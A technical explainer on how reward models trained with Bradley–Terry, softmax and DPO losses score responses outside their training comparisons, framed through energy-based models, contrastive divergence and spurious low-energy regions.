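# How contrastive training shapes reward-model scores on out-of-distribution responses

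## Reward models, energies and contrastive training

A reward model is a function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, a prediction of how much people would like that response. Developers use it in place of human judges when they train a language model, because people can compare tens of thousands of responses but cannot rate everything the model writes. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model learns from comparisons among a limited set of responses, but its scores are then used to train a language model that can write anything. How it scores responses unlike the ones compared depends on the training loss and on which responses' scores the loss lowers.

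### From comparisons to a policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are a well-documented example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors and asking them to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairs per ranking. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts, and most of the responses came from the team's own supervised models, which were versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on answers written by contractors. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so individual labels reflect a fair amount of noise or difference in taste.

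*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) points out that teams often reduce such rankings to a chosen and a rejected response. This discards information about how much better the chosen response was. The judge can also be a language model. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt.

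The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. An ordinary language model's last layer turns the final hidden state, a long vector of numbers, into a score for every possible next token. Developers replace it with a layer that has one output, the "scalar head". Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, write the reward as r(x, y) = φᵀe(x, y), where e(x, y) is the final hidden vector and φ is a vector of learned weights. Two responses with nearly the same e therefore get nearly the same reward, whether or not anyone compared them.

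A reward model's scores depend mostly on the function that all responses share. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast preference data with a public arena that ranks whole language models. In that arena, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. A response in a preference dataset is typically compared with only one other response, once. N responses then come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating N scores separately takes on the order of N log N. The reward model instead fits a function of the hidden vectors and uses it to score both the training responses and new ones.

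Developers then use the reward model to improve the policy, which is the language model they want to optimize. They also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy π_ref. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the weights unchanged. It draws n responses from π_ref, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the distribution of the returned response y to a prompt x as n · π_ref(y|x) · F(r(x, y))ⁿ⁻¹, where F(r) is the share of reference responses that score below r. The last factor is the probability that the other n − 1 responses all score lower.

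The alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that many later projects share. The objective has a reward term and a penalty:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from the policy π.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to curb over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Best-of-n also limits drift, because its KL divergence from the reference cannot exceed log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 1.84 for n = 16 and only 5.91 for n = 1,000.

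The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents collecting preference data, training a pairwise reward model on it, and optimizing the policy using PPO with a KL penalty as the standard pipeline. It also covers newer methods that train the policy directly on preferences.

### Reading a reward as a negative energy

An energy-based model gives every item a number, its energy, and turns energies into probabilities by a fixed rule:

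p(y|x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(−E(x, y′)) over all possible responses y′.

Responses with lower energy have higher probability, and the partition function Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. We can read a reward model as an energy-based model by setting E(x, y) = −r(x, y). This doesn't change the network, and the highest-scoring response has the lowest energy.

According to *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022), E can be any function that returns one scalar per input, provided that Z is finite. This condition can fail for text. If length is unlimited, there are infinitely many strings, and Z diverges if rewards never fall below some floor. Capping the length keeps Z finite. Hong and colleagues instead assume that people could only ever rate a finite set of responses as best, and that all other responses have a reward of minus infinity. No scalar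 head outputs minus infinity, so a trained network cannot satisfy this assumption exactly.

A finite sum can still be hopeless to compute. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, worked with a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, which puts about 10¹⁸⁸ terms in Z. Comparisons avoid the problem, because two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x):

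p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x) = exp(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Preference training only ever uses ratios of this sort.

Energies turn up once more in the policy. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, start from the known solution of the KL-penalized objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with a Z(x) that now includes π_ref and β.

The optimal policy is also an energy-based model, in which the reward reweights the reference policy. If two responses are equally likely under π_ref and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy produces the higher-reward response 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. Its energy is −r/β − log π_ref, which combines the reward with the response's probability under π_ref. The reward model's own energy is −r, and from here on, unqualified "energy" means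 −r.

"Energy" has another use in this literature. Lochab and Zhang's "energy-based reward model" assigns energies to reward values and does not use them to rank responses. Given the hidden vector of one response, it measures how plausible a particular reward, such as 1.3, is for that response.

### The two losses on one set of scores

Restrict the energy-based model to two candidates, a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. The probability of picking y_w is exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)), which equals σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function. The negative logarithm of that probability is the Bradley–Terry loss:

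−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The name comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons that is also used to rank sports teams. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions under which human labels follow this model. Each response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. The sigmoid is partly a convenience, since a normal distribution would give a slightly different loss.

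The softmax loss allows several negatives y₁, …, y_K for one preferred response:

−log [ exp(r(x, y_w)) / ( exp(r(x, y_w)) + Σₖ exp(r(x, yₖ)) ) ].

With K = 1, the softmax loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose a reward model gives responses A, B, C and D to one prompt the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and A is the preferred response. The Bradley–Terry loss on A and B is −log σ(1) = 0.313. The softmax loss on A against B, C and D is log(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻² + e⁻³) = 0.440. The last two columns of the table show how strongly one step of gradient descent would push each score if the scores could be adjusted independently.

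| Response | Reward | Energy | Push, Bradley–Terry (A, B) | Push, softmax (A; B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 2 | −2 | +0.269 | +0.356 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −0.269 | −0.237 |
| C | 0 | 0 | none | −0.087 |
| D | −1 | 1 | none | −0.032 |

In both losses, the upward and downward pushes on the scores cancel, and most of the softmax loss's downward push falls on B, the highest-scoring negative. Adding 100 to all four scores changes neither loss. Neither loss directly pushes on a response outside the table, whatever its score. In a real network, however, the scores can't move independently, so a training step that lowers B's score also changes the score of every response with a similar hidden vector, without any label to check the direction or size of the change.

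If A, B, C and D were the only possible responses, 0.440 would be the exact negative log-likelihood of A, because the denominator would be the full partition function. With real text, the loss replaces the partition function's 10¹⁸⁸ terms with a handful of negatives.

InstructGPT treats rankings in a way that falls between the two losses. It averages the Bradley–Terry loss over all pairs, so the ranking A, B, C, D would give six terms that average 0.207, and the pair C and D would count as much as the pair A and B.

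Both losses also work without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss, and Dai and Du treat this as the two-candidate case of the softmax loss. Hong and colleagues extend it with "strong" negatives, which are rejected responses to the same prompt, and "weak" negatives, which are responses to other prompts.

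### Rare responses and bad responses

The analogy between reward models and energy-based models is limited because most energy-based models are density models, which learn how common something is, while a reward model should learn how good it is. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, defines the energy of a text under a language model as −log P(y), which measures only how rare the text is. Hong and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, where they separate how likely people are to rate a response as best from how likely a model is to write it.

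Suppose a language model, when asked for a proof, writes a particular correct proof once in ten thousand tries and a particular wrong one once in ten. Under the density reading, the correct proof has an energy of 9.2 and the wrong one 2.3. A good reward model gives the correct proof the lower energy.

This changes what counts as an error. A density model has a fixed total probability to distribute, so if its training photographs contain no television static, static should have high energy. If it has low energy instead, we know that is a mistake without looking at the image. For a reward model, absence from the training data alone doesn't show that a low energy is wrong. A response unlike anything in the comparisons may be nonsense or the best answer anyone has written, so someone has to judge it first. Results about density models can still apply to reward models where they concern the mechanics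 of the loss, but the conclusion that unfamiliar regions should have high energy does not automatically apply.

In some cases, unfamiliar responses are also bad. For example, Hong and colleagues' weak negatives are responses to a different prompt, so they are almost never the preferred answer to the current one. This inference is safe because the response doesn't match the prompt, and it would hold however common the text was.

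The loss also affects what the score measures. In the form that Dai and Du call ranking noise-contrastive estimation, the softmax divides each exp(−E) by the probability that the source of negatives assigns to that item, so the fitted energy describes the density of the positives. The softmax loss above omits this division. If a model is trained with that loss, using human-written answers as positives and a language model's samples as negatives, its score measures how much more typical a response is of the humans than of the language model. This may not match what a judge would prefer.

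### What counts as out of distribution

Text can be out of distribution in several ways. The prompt may be of a kind that was rare in training. InstructGPT's dataset, for example, was over 96% English, and only 3.5% of the prompts for its reward model asked for classification. The response may be in an unfamiliar style, or far longer than anything the annotators saw. It may also be one that no current model would produce on its own, such as the result of a long search for high scores. A reward model trained mostly on the outputs of supervised models may have had no similar training examples, even if the response is in fluent English and answers an everyday prompt.

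Here an out-of-distribution (OOD) response is one of a kind that is absent from, or very rare in, the reward model's training comparisons, even if the prompt is ordinary. Almost every long response is new word for word, so the definition depends on kinds of response, which makes being OOD a matter of degree. It also depends only on the preference data. A network may have been pretrained on thousands of sonnets, but if no annotator ever compared two, a sonnet is OOD for its reward head. Low probability under the reference policy is a useful but imperfect proxy, because it can reflect training data other than the comparisons.

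Suppose we add a fifth, OOD response to the four in the table, and the reward model gives it a score of 3. Three claims about that score are easy to confuse.

- **Unconstrained.** Other settings of the model would fit every comparison equally well and give this response a different score. That is a fact about the data and the loss. The 3 might still be right, or too low.
- **Overestimated.** The score exceeds what the true reward, or the gold reward that stands in for it in a simulation, would give. Because the scores have no fixed zero, the claim has to rest on differences: the model places this response 1 above A, and if careful judges prefer A, the model overrates it. Only a judgement of the response itself can establish this.
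- **Exploited.** Optimization makes the policy produce the overrated response more often. For that the search has to reach it. If the reference policy writes this response once in a million draws, best-of-16 will come across it about once in 62,500 attempts. Reinforcement learning takes many more samples and shifts the distribution it samples from as it goes, so the same response may come within its reach.

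## What a preference loss fixes and what it leaves free

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, which is mostly harmless. The loss also doesn't determine the score of any response that nobody compared, so the scores of OOD responses depend on the network's architecture and the course of training.

### What the comparisons determine

Suppose annotators compare two responses to one prompt, A and B, many times and prefer A 75% of the time. They never see a third possible response, C. With d = r_A − r_B, the average loss is

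−0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d).

When 75% of labels prefer one response, the derivative of the expected loss is σ(d) − 0.75, where d is that response's score minus the other's. The loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.75, which gives d = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. This minimum loss is 0.562, the entropy of the labels.

Scores of 1.10 for A and 0 for B reach this minimum, and they still do if we add to both any number c(x) that depends only on the prompt. This shift doesn't change which response best-of-n returns, and it doesn't change the optimal KL-penalized policy because it cancels against Z(x). It matters only when we compare raw scores across prompts, where a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show which response is better. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix these offsets relative to one another. Sun and colleagues argue for collecting such comparisons because they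 see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt.

C's score does not appear in the loss. If A stays at 1.10 and B at 0, the loss is 0.562 whether C is −50, 0.5 or 50. Yet C essentially never beats A under the first reward model, beats it 35% of the time under the second, and essentially always beats it under the third.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version of this. Apart from constants, the expected Bradley–Terry loss is a weighted average of KL divergences, one for each pair of responses, between the true preference probability and the one that the scores imply. Each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the data, so a pair that never occurs has zero weight. If some set of scores can reproduce all the true probabilities, minimizing the loss recovers those probabilities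 for the compared pairs.

How often each pair appears in the data affects even the scores of compared responses when no set of scores fits all the preference rates. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If the three pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest when all three responses have the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. If one pair is more common, the scores that minimize the loss fit that pair more closely.

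A response can also get its score indirectly. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time even though nobody compared them. This prediction relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and it can change a lot when the probabilities on trained pairs change slightly. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example with two models trained on the same data. Both give response k a 2% chance of beating response j, but one gives response i a 99.99% chance of beating k and the other gives it 98.01%. As a result, the first model gives i a 99.5% chance of beating j, and the second gives it 50.1%. The two-point difference on the trained pair (i, k) would be hard to notice, since both models are almost certain that i wins.

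Such chains need comparisons that link the responses. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), if the comparisons connect all the items, requiring the scores to sum to zero determines them. Most preference datasets are far from connected. When each response appears in only one comparison, the data consist of isolated pairs, each with its own free offset. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, a model that fits the four scores separately has no basis for ranking A against C, even though all four responses are in the training data.

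### Why a network still gives C a score

A reward model with a linear head, r(x, y) = φᵀe(x, y), uses the same weights φ for every score. Let p = σ(r_w − r_l) be the model's current probability for the label it is training on, and η the learning rate. One step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry loss gives

φ ← φ + η(1 − p)(e_w − e_l),

so C's score changes by

η(1 − p) · e_Cᵀ(e_w − e_l).

The inner product on the right measures how far C's features point in the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. C's score rises if its features point that way and doesn't change if they are orthogonal to it. After many steps, C's score is its value at initialization plus a weighted sum of these inner products over the training pairs. Any part of e_C that is orthogonal to every training difference keeps its initial contribution, so two training runs that start from different random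 heads can give C different scores while agreeing on every training pair.

These formulas assume that the hidden vectors stay fixed. When training also changes the rest of the network, the same expression holds for a small step if we replace each hidden vector with the gradient of that response's score with respect to all the weights. It is then much harder to predict which responses' scores will move together.

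A linear Bradley–Terry model is logistic regression on the difference between two items' features. Sun and colleagues trace it to work from 1973 and illustrate its appeal with sports, where an analyst may want to rate a new team from its composition or funding before it has played a match. The drawback is that the new team may be unlike any team that has played.

Suppose a reward model uses only one feature, the length of a response in hundreds of words. In every training pair, the preferred response has length 3 and the rejected one has length 2. If training stops when the weight is 2, the preferred responses score 6 and the rejected ones score 4. A response of length 10 scores 20, which is 14 more than the preferred training responses. That gap implies odds of about 1.2 million to one that an annotator would prefer the longer response, although no annotator saw a response longer than 300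 words.

Other functions of length L fit the training pairs equally well:

| Reward function | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2L | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 2L up to L = 3, then constant | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2L up to L = 3, then falling by 2 per unit | 4 | 6 | −8 |

The training loss is 0.127 in all three rows. A linear head without a bias term can only represent the first, so the model's form determines what the comparisons don't. The table doesn't show that 20 is too high, since a thousand-word answer is right for some prompts. But people usually tire of length at some point, and the model couldn't have learned where from any pair in this dataset.

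The next gradient step makes the disagreement larger. At a weight of 2, 1 − p is 0.119, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.012. This raises the preferred response's score by 0.036 and the score of the response of length 10 by 0.119, more than three times as much. The rejected response's score also rises, by 0.024.

The loss on these pairs at weight w is log(1 + e⁻ʷ), which keeps falling as w grows and never reaches a minimum. This happens whenever some setting of the weights ranks every training pair correctly, because doubling the weights then doubles every margin and lowers every term of the loss. The loss is 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.00005 at w = 10. These look almost the same on a training curve, but the lead of the length-10 response grows from 35 to 70. Gradient descent slows down as the loss flattens, so going from 5 to 10 takes roughly 150 times as many steps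 as reaching 5 did. In practice, w stops growing because of early stopping or a penalty on large weights.

This problem has long been known in the statistics of paired comparisons. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* explains that if an item beats every opponent it meets, its estimated score diverges to infinity. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (2004) provides algorithms for finding the outcomes whose estimated probability is exactly 0 or 1. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology have a method for identifying pairs of items whose ratio of strengths (the exponential of the score difference) is zero, infinite or unconstrained by the data.

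Disagreement among annotators keeps the weight finite in the length example. If the longer response wins only 75% of the time, the best weight is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the response of length 10 still scores 7.7 higher than the highest-scoring training response. But noisy labels don't guarantee finite weights in a real reward model. If the hidden vector has at least as many entries as there are comparisons, and the feature differences are linearly independent, a linear head can fit any set of labels perfectly, including the mistaken ones.

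Shared features also make a reward model useful, and some theoretical results support them. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on fixed embeddings will predict preference probabilities accurately if it has enough comparisons and the true reward is smooth. The error in this theorem is an average over pairs like those in the training data, so it can be small even when the scores of OOD responses are badly wrong. The bound is also weak in high dimensions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls as n^(−s/(s + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d the dimension of the embedding and s a measure of smoothness. With s = 2 and d = 4,096, ten times as much data would lower it by about 0.1%. But this is a worst-case bound, and real embeddings probably behave as if they had far fewer dimensions.

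### When preferring a response lowers its score

In the length example, a step that favoured the longer response also raised the rejected response's score. A comparison can also lower the score of the response that won it. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) studies when this can happen. It calls a learning algorithm monotone if adding a comparison that a response wins, or strengthening an existing one in its favour, never lowers that response's score.

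Their simplest counterexample uses two features. Response a has the embedding (1, 0), response b has (2, 0), and an annotator prefers a. The difference a − b is (−1, 0), so the update lowers the first weight. Starting from zero weights with a learning rate of 1, the new weights are (−0.5, 0), and the scores are −0.5 for a and −1 for b. The model now correctly ranks a above b. But a third response c, which has the embedding (0, 1) and was not in any comparison, still scores 0, so the update that favoured a over b also put c above both.

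The model here is linear, so the complexity of neural networks isn't the cause. Under the update rule, a's score rises only if e_aᵀ(e_a − e_b) is positive, meaning the inner product of a and b is smaller than the squared length of a. The counterexample violates this condition because the inner product is 2 and the squared length is 1. Fageot and colleagues show that, with two alternatives, a model is monotone exactly when the embeddings are identical or their inner product is no larger than either squared length. With a single feature and any number of alternatives, a model is monotone only if all positive values of the feature are equal and all negative values are equal. A reward based on length alone therefore isn't monotone if any two responses have different lengths.

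The classical model, which fits a separate score for each alternative, is monotone, but it can't generalize. Fageot and colleagues use a version with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which adds a penalty on the squared scores. The penalty removes both freedoms of the plain loss, so the solution is unique. An alternative that nobody has compared gets a score of exactly 0. If we add such a prior with variance 1 to the example of A and B, with 100 comparisons, A scores 0.54, B scores −0.54 and C scores 0. C ranks in the middle only because of the prior, and we still know nothing about its quality.

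Fageot and colleagues restrict the embeddings to get both generalization and monotonicity. Their main theorem covers "diffusion embeddings", which meet a condition on the matrix of inner products between alternatives. The clearest example is a set of non-overlapping categories, such as YouTube channels. If a video's score is the sum of a score for its channel and a residual of its own, winning a comparison never lowers the video's score. In their simulations, models with this structure needed far fewer comparisons than the classical model to reach the same accuracy. However, combining two systems of categories, each of which preserves monotonicity by itself, can produce an embedding that isn't monotone.

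Random embeddings are a somewhat closer analogy to a language model's hidden vectors. Fageot and colleagues drew Gaussian embeddings for 2 to 15 alternatives with 1 to 15 features and found that monotonicity was likely with many features per alternative and rare with many alternatives per feature. A reward model has thousands of features but must score a practically unlimited number of responses, which looks like the unfavourable case. However, the experiment is tiny, and training shapes a network's features in ways that random draws don't capture.

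Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, extend the question to a general framework that includes DPO. They observe that training on a preference for y over z can lower both the probability and the reward of y, but prove that a weaker property, "local pairwise monotonicity", holds under mild assumptions. For a linear head, one step on a pair changes the gap r_w − r_l by η(1 − p) times the squared length of e_w − e_l, which is never negative. The loss therefore reliably moves the gap in favor of the preferred response, but where the two responses end up relative to all others depends on the embeddings.

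### An energy model with only one solution

Hong and colleagues argue for replacing the Bradley–Terry model because the preference loss does not fully determine the reward. They consider DPO, whose reward is the log-ratio r_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The optimal policy for the KL-penalized objective is the one for which r_θ(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) is an offset that depends only on the prompt. Training with the DPO loss is supposed to reach this policy, but that conclusion requires the Bradley–Terry model to have a single maximum-likelihood solution, and Hong and colleagues point out that it often has many.

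A proposition in their appendix covers the case of C. If some response y* never appears in a comparison, the Bradley–Terry loss has no unique minimizer. With log-ratio rewards, we can't change the score of y* alone, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. But we can raise the probability of y* and scale down the probabilities of all other responses by a common factor. Suppose the policy gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.10 and y* 0.01. Raising y* to 0.50 means multiplying everything else by 0.505, so A falls to 0.152 and B to 0.051. The ratio of A to B is still three to one, so the DPO loss has not changed, even though the policy now produces y*, which nobody has judged, half the time.

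Hong and colleagues list other ways to lose uniqueness, such as comparisons that don't connect all the responses, or a single response that wins every comparison. They cite *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) for the weakest known conditions that rule out such cases, and say they know of no study of how to apply these conditions to DPO. Strictly speaking, the conditions would have to hold for every possible prompt.

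Their alternative, the Infinite Preference Model, is an energy-based model with energy −r_true. Its p(y|x) is the probability that people prefer y to all other possible responses, and the trained model q_θ has the same form with r_θ in place of r_true. They prove that the expected negative log-likelihood, −Σ p(y|x) log q_θ(y|x), has a unique minimizer, which satisfies r_θ = r_true + c(x). This loss is smallest only when q_θ = p, and taking logarithms of both sides gives this equation. The log-ratio form also fixes c(x), because only one offset makes the policy's probabilities sum to one.

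The theorem assumes that all but finitely many responses have a reward of minus infinity, which keeps the partition function finite. It also requires p(y|x), the probability that each response is the best of all. Someone who knew that distribution would already know the true reward up to an offset. The Bradley–Terry loss does just as well under equally generous conditions. Pukdee and colleagues show that it determines every difference in score if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data include every pair of responses to a prompt. The energy model's uniqueness guarantee therefore comes from including every response in the loss.

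With limited data, the two losses differ in how they handle a response that nobody has seen. Take A and B again and count each comparison as an observation of the best response, so that A is best 75% of the time, B 25% and C never. Suppose also that these are the only three possible responses. With A at 1.10 and B at 0, the losses are:

| Score of C | Bradley–Terry loss | Loss normalized over A, B and C |
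|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 0 | 0.562 | 0.785 |
| 1.10 | 0.562 | 1.122 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 4.203 |

The normalized loss keeps falling as response C's score goes to minus infinity, so training pushes C's energy as high as it can. Annotators never saw C, but the loss doesn't distinguish an unseen response from a rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss describes the annotators' choice more accurately because it covers only the two responses they compared.

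Full normalization removes this freedom by treating every unseen response as bad. That is right for almost all possible strings, which are nonsense, but it can make a reward model underrate the best responses. Hong and colleagues touch on this problem when they justify using the preferred response of a pair as a stand-in for the best possible response, arguing that only a finite number of responses could be better. That may be true, but a search for improvements ought to find those better responses.

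### What a finite set of negatives gives back

The full sum is infeasible to compute for text, so Hong and colleagues approximate it with a loss they call Energy Preference Alignment (EPA). EPA is the softmax loss with log-ratio rewards, and its denominator sums over the preferred response, the strong negatives for the same prompt, and weak negatives from other prompts in the same training batch. They added the weak negatives because of a preliminary experiment with DPO. After training, responses to the wrong prompt had log-ratio rewards not much lower than those of ordinary rejected responses, although their true rewards must be far lower. This fits the theory, since DPO never compares such responses with anything.

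The theoretical support for EPA comes from earlier work by Schröder and colleagues on fitting energy-based models to discrete data. The idealized procedure randomly perturbs each preferred response and draws negatives that could have led to the same perturbed result. If the perturbation satisfies a symmetry condition, the error of the estimate approaches zero as the numbers of preferred responses and negatives go to infinity. Hong and colleagues instead chose EPA's negatives by a rule of thumb, that they should be related to the preferred response but also vary widely. They note that the theorem's condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

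EPA did better than DPO in the paper's benchmarks, but the theorem's uniqueness result doesn't apply to it. The largest setting used 13 negatives for each preferred response. If C is not among them, the loss doesn't include its score, and everything said above about the Bradley–Terry loss applies again. Drawing new weak negatives in every batch helps, but even if every response in the dataset eventually served as a negative for every other prompt, the loss would still contain no response from outside the dataset. Weak negatives add evidence about answers that don't match the prompt. The loss would still allow any score for an unusually long answer that does match, and the network would again extrapolate from shared features.

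In their summary for a general audience, Hong and colleagues locate the flaw in DPO's implicit rewards and write that the Bradley–Terry model "performs adequately" for training separate reward models. The argument about unseen responses still applies to separate reward models, in a simpler form. Their scores don't depend on probabilities that must sum to one, so we can change C's score without changing any other. Developers could also train a separate reward head with the EPA loss, since any scalar score can replace the log-ratio. However, the claim about reaching the optimal policy no longer applies, because it requires the reward and the policy to be the same network. The offset c(x) also becomes free again, even under full normalization.

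The log-ratio reward also has an upper limit, which is an advantage over a separate linear head. Because a probability can't exceed one, r_θ(x, y) can be at most β log(1/π_ref(y|x)). With β = 0.1, a response that the reference policy writes once in a million tries can't have a reward above 1.4. The limit is loose for long texts because their probabilities are tiny, and a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ could reach 9.2. A linear head has no such limit, so its score for C can grow for as long as the weights do.

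## How the choice of negatives leaves false low-energy regions

Nobody can compute a loss over every possible text, so a small set of negatives has to represent the rest. Researchers who train energy-based density models have worked on how to choose these negatives since the 1980s. In a density model, low energy means that an item is common, so a region of rare items with low energy is always a mistake, called a false low-energy region or "spurious mode". "Energy" has this meaning until the discussion returns to reward models.

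Hopfield networks, an early model of memory, already had this problem. Each neuron in such a network is on (+1) or off (−1). The network stores a pattern μ by adding μᵢμⱼ to the connection Tᵢⱼ between neurons i and j, which lowers the pattern's energy, −Σ Tᵢⱼμᵢμⱼ. To recall a memory, it starts from a partial pattern and flips neurons one at a time until no flip would lower the energy. *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer, 1983) points out that the network can also settle on patterns that nobody stored. If it has stored "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey", and grey resembles white and black equally, it may settle on "Walter, grey".

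Their remedy, "unlearning", starts the network in a random state, lets it settle, and subtracts a small multiple of the resulting pattern from the connections. In a simulation with 32 neurons and five memories, each step subtracted 1% of what storing a pattern adds. Random starts then led to false patterns less often, and the easiest memory to reach went from three times as accessible as the hardest to 1.4 times. Nobody had to list the false patterns, because the network's own dynamics led to them. But those dynamics also led to real memories, which too much unlearning destroyed. Likelihood training avoids this by lowering the energy of the data again at every step.

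### The two halves of the likelihood gradient

For one item y, the negative log-likelihood is −log p(y) = E(y) + log Z. Only log Z involves the other items, and its gradient with respect to the model's weights is

∇ log Z = −(1/Z) Σ exp(−E(y′)) ∇E(y′) = −Σ p(y′) ∇E(y′).

This is minus the average of ∇E over the model's own distribution. Averaging the whole loss over the data gives

∇L = ⟨∇E⟩_data − ⟨∇E⟩_model.

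Gradient descent moves against ∇L, so it lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of samples from the model. The data term is traditionally called the "wake" or positive phase, and the sample term is called the "sleep" or negative phase (Osindero, 2004, *Contrastive Topographic Models*).

If the energies could move independently, a step with learning rate η would change E(y) by η(p_model(y) − p_data(y)). Energy rises wherever the model assigns more probability than the data distribution does, and the changes stop only when the two distributions agree. The pushes from the softmax on responses A to D in the first table follow the same rule, with the model's probabilities computed over those four responses alone.

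Exact training removes false low-energy regions because it draws its negatives from the model's own samples, and some of those samples fall in these regions. A region that wrongly holds 30% of the probability supplies 30% of the negatives, even if nobody knew it existed. The correction slows as the region's share of the probability shrinks, because the region supplies fewer negatives. A region with a one-in-a-million share hardly ever supplies one.

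Drawing the samples is difficult. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that favours moves to lower energy and, if it runs long enough, visits every region in proportion to its probability. Du, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy-Based Model* that this often takes exponentially long. Osindero adds that it is hard to tell whether a chain has run long enough.

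### Chains that start at the data

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed a shortcut. Start a chain at each data point, run it for a few steps, often only one, and use the endpoint as the negative. Each negative closely resembles its data point, which cancels much of the sampling noise, and Hinton compares this to matched pairs in a clinical trial. The method, contrastive divergence, approximately minimizes

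KL(p_data ‖ p_model) − KL(p_n ‖ p_model),

where p_n is the distribution of the chains after n steps.

Suppose a model's energy has two wells of equal width with a high barrier between them. All the data lie in the near well, but the far well is deeper by 2, so it holds e²/(1 + e²), or 88%, of the probability. With exact sampling, 88% of the negatives would come from the far well and raise its energy. If each well's energy is a single adjustable number and the learning rate is 0.1, the far well's share falls to 1% after about 530 steps and to 0.1% after about 5,000.

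With contrastive divergence, every chain starts in the near well. If the barrier rises 15 above the floor of that well, a standard sampler accepts a jump from the floor to the top with probability e⁻¹⁵, or about one in 3.3 million. In practice, all the negatives stay in the near well, where they raise the energy as much as the data lower it, and the far well's energy doesn't change. The objective is the difference between two KL divergences, which both equal log(1 + e²) = 2.13, so it is zero and training appears to have finished. Hinton notes in a footnote to his paper that contrastive divergence can be small even when the model is far from the data, if the chain mixes slowly enough.

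Hinton also acknowledged that a model might give high probability to distant regions that the chains never visit. He thought this unlikely if the log-probability is smooth and training constrains its height and curvature at the data points. His argument is reasonable near the data, but smoothness limits only how fast a function changes, and even a small slope can produce a large change over a long distance. The reward 2L in the length example is smooth and fits every training pair, yet it gives a response of length 10 a score of 20.

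One of Hinton's own examples has a low-energy region without data. He fitted a product of 15 simple distributions to clusters of points on a grid with one position empty. When he ran long chains from random starting points, the model also generated points at the empty position. Like "Walter, grey", these points combine familiar parts in a new way. Whether they count as errors depends on why the position was empty, and we can't learn that from the training points.

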